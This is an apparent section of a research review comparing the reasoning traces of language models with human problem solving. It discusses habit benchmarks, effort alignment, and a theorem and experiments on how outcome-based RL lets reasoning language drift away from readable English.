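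Repeated checking of settled results looks like another difference, but these scores can't confirm it. Marjanović and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that DeepSeek-R1 keeps returning to ways of framing a problem it has already explored, which hinders it from trying others. Kang and colleagues found that most reflections left the answer unchanged. But Li and colleagues' scale stops at 2, so a trace with ten checks of the same result can score no higher than one with two useful checks. A fair comparison would count how often people recheck an answer they already have.

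### Testing models for recommended habits

The CogTest benchmark takes its categories from *Habits of Mind*, a list of 16 habits that the educators Art Costa and Bena Kallick associated with successful problem solving. The habits include persisting, striving for accuracy, and "thinking about thinking". In *Towards Understanding the Cognitive Habits of Large Reasoning Models*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2025) wrote or selected 25 tasks for each habit that didn't mention the habit. They gave the tasks to 13 reasoning models and to three ordinary models prompted to think first. GPT-4.1-mini credited a model with a habit only if it could quote a sentence from the model's reasoning trace as evidence.

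Reasoning models showed many of the habits. Ordinary models communicated as clearly and precisely but showed much less thinking about thinking. DeepSeek-R1 showed "responding with wonderment and awe" in only 8 of 25 tasks.

Dong and colleagues call these habits humanlike, but they tested no people. The list describes what educators hope to see, and people's actual behavior can be very different. In the transcripts collected by Wurgaft and colleagues, people rarely worked backward even when it might have helped. CogTest also counts a habit only when a sentence states it. A model that writes "Wait, did I miss anything?" can therefore pass without checking, while a model that checks silently, as Qwen did late in its Countdown training, would fail.

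The same difficulty affects any study that starts from a list of human categories. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labels each sentence of a trace using episodes that the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld developed to describe how people solve problems. This makes model traces easier to compare with human work, but such a scheme has no label for reasoning that people don't use.

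### Effort and mistakes

Some researchers compare how much effort people and models spend on problems instead of what they write. De Varda and colleagues compared people's reaction times with models' reasoning traces and found that problems that took people longer also took models more reasoning. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found the same for problems that ask for a plausible explanation, where a problem's form gives no obvious clue to its difficulty. People and models also tended to make similar mistakes. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that a larger reasoning budget didn't change how well a model's effort matched people's, though it tested only two models from one family.

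If models and people put more effort into the same problems, that is weak evidence that they use a similar method, because a program that tries every possibility also takes longer on problems with more possibilities. Similar mistakes are more informative, since two different methods usually fail on different problems. But a model could also have learned common human mistakes from text.

Outside mathematics and code, even the models' answers resemble people's less closely. *CogGym* (2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments in commonsense reasoning. The best model accounted for 59% of the variation in human judgments on the text experiments, while the judgments of one half of the participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's.

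### Why some resemblance is expected

A model's reasoning might look human for at least two reasons. The model might have learned its habits from human text, or the problems might favor the same habits in anything that solves them. Li and colleagues find that much the same elements predict success in people and models, and they lean toward the second explanation.

Some small models provide evidence that human text isn't always necessary for learning to backtrack. The model that Wei and Kim trained on mazes learned to backtrack efficiently without seeing any human language. Backtracking also doesn't show that a model thinks like a person, since search programs do it too. Human text better explains the wording of the reasoning, such as the "wait" and "hmm" that base models write before any RL.

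Models may also pick up human phrasing from text written by other models. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 had strikingly similar habits. When asked to reply to a student who had stopped attending sessions, both planned, in nearly the same words, to acknowledge the situation, avoid prying and perhaps offer flexibility. The researchers suggest that similar training could have produced this, or that Qwen's pretraining data included text from earlier models. In the second case, Qwen would have learned the human phrasing indirectly, through those models.

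Similar wording doesn't show that a similar process produced the answer, and on some tasks the answer hardly depends on the trace. Psychologists faced a similar problem with think-aloud transcripts, since people may leave out or misreport what they do. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore included a silent control group. Thinking aloud slowed people down by about seven seconds per puzzle, but the same puzzles were hard for both groups, which suggests that both solved them in much the same way.

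### Why outcome-based RL permits language drift

A reward for the final answer gives the model no direct reason to keep its reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how far a trace can depart from ordinary language under such a reward. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P^{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

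Here $x$ is a question, and $P^{\text{human}}$ gives the probability that people would write each trace and answer. The KL divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for something people would write approaches zero.

They prove that outcome-based RL sets no upper limit on this drift. Imagine a model $\pi^*$ that always gives the best answer, but only after the trace that people would be least likely to write. Now blend it with the starting model $\pi_0$:

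$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right)\pi^*$$

As $n$ grows, the expected reward never falls, because $\pi^*$ answers at least as well as any other model. But the probability of every other trace shrinks toward zero, so the drift grows without limit. Fine-tuning on examples limits the drift, because the model must keep giving reasonable probability to a fixed set of texts.

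The proof assumes that texts have a maximum length, that people and models give every possible text a nonzero probability, and that the reward depends only on the final answer. It also treats any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls as a training run. Real training is much more restricted because it takes small steps based on the model's own samples, and a model that has learned from human text would almost never sample the least human trace. The theorem shows what the reward allows, but not where training is likely to go. The limit for fine-tuning may also be enormous, because it depends on the text most underrepresented in the examples relative to human writing.

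Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the traces, so the proof doesn't show that readable reasoning lowers accuracy. Suppose a model's traces match human writing exactly, and people answer a question wrongly 10% of the time whatever their trace. If the model answers correctly 99% of the time, its drift is about 0.14. At 99.9999%, the drift is about 1.06, and it grows without limit as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even though its traces stay the same.

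Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem's drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that this still counts as drift, because if a trace would lead people to a wrong answer but the model follows it with the right one, the trace must mean something different from what people take it to mean. This is reasonable for problems people can't solve. But the theorem doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose in practice if its trace had to be readable, and they haven't yet tested this by experiment.

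### Small models that drifted

The theorems don't prove that drift will happen. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that it happens when the base model can't already do the task, because a model that has to discover new behavior may also develop new ways of writing.

To test this, they trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K word problems, using either RL or fine-tuning on worked solutions, with five runs of each. They then cut the traces short at ten points and asked three other small models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. A trace counted as legible if these models could guess the answer from part of it.

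| Model | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Legibility after RL, compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

The last column gives the area between the two legibility curves, and a negative number means the RL traces were harder to follow. The results changed little when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. The accuracy before RL counts a correct answer even if the model then continued to an unrelated question. All three base models did this, so much of Qwen's training only taught it to stop after answering.

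For Llama and Gemma, traces from RL runs were also harder for other runs of the same model to follow than traces from fine-tuning runs. Each RL run seems to have developed its own way of writing.

This fits the hypothesis, but three models and one set of problems can't establish it. Llama's 8% accuracy also doesn't show that the task required new behavior. If it had an 8% chance on each problem, it would solve more than 99% of them at least once in 64 tries, giving RL plenty of correct responses to reinforce. Fine-tuning on clear, concise worked solutions may also have made the traces easier to follow, which could explain the gap even if RL didn't make them harder. Comparing both with the base model's own traces would help separate these explanations.

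The printed traces are odd but easy to understand. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and Llama's RL trace gives the calculation as "2 - 25 = 23". In another, a groomer charges $100 with a 30% discount, and the trace calls the $100 "the total cost of the dog" before giving the correct price of $70. The wording of both traces differs from that of the fine-tuned versions, but they use the same school arithmetic.

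### Odd words in deployed models

Larger models sometimes write reasoning that is much harder to read. DeepSeek-AI reported that R1-Zero mixed languages, particularly English and Chinese, within a trace. Training it to use one language made the traces more readable but reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, so mixing alone may not be a departure from human language.

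They also reprint a passage from GPT-5's internal reasoning that came to light during an evaluation by METR and includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", which have no apparent connection to the task. A milder example is the style that some users call "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. One online translator turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." The original sentence is compressed technical jargon, which human programmers also write.

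Unreadable text can still help the model. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2025 study in which Jose removed the illegible passages from frontier models' traces and performance fell considerably. They also cite Zhu and colleagues, who used prompts alone to compress text into a form that models can read but people can't. A model can therefore use unreadable text without any further RL. Commercial models also go through several kinds of training, so their odd vocabulary is weak evidence about what a reward for correct answers does.

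### New strategies and new words

A trace can be unfamiliar because of its method, its wording or both:

| | Familiar wording | Unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar strategy** | Substituting a solution back into an equation to check it | Llama's "2 - 25 = 23" |
| **Unfamiliar strategy** | A method nobody has used, explained in plain English | Possibly some illegible passages, but nobody can tell from the words alone |

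A method that is new to the model may still resemble human problem solving. Abdulsalam and colleagues observed shortcuts in which one step replaced several. These resemble what psychologists call chunking, where practice lets a person treat several steps as one.

The clearest way to separate strategy from wording is to use problems whose structure is already available to a program. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses artificial arithmetic problems, in which every quantity and dependency is recorded, to study what a reader can infer from a trace. If a program can match each strange sentence to an ordinary valid step, only the wording is new. If the model reliably gets correct answers but no sequence of ordinary steps fits its trace, it may have a new strategy, or it may be working out the answer without writing down the steps.

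For text that no program can check, a researcher could translate the odd passages into plain English and let the model continue from the translation. If accuracy held up, the odd wording probably didn't matter. A drop would be harder to interpret, because von Recum and colleagues found that rewording an ordinary trace also lowers accuracy. The researcher would therefore need to reword some readable passages too and compare the two drops.

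A model's pattern of failures provides evidence about its reasoning that doesn't depend on reading the trace. In the Game of 24, people solved 20% of the puzzles that required division, compared with 59% of the others, and nearly half of those who failed the division puzzles never tried dividing. A model that searched as people do should have the same weakness. The same method can compare two models. If the same problems were hard for a model with strange traces and for a version that wrote plain English, the two would probably be using the same strategy. If each easily solved problems that the other failed, they would probably differ in strategy as well as wording.
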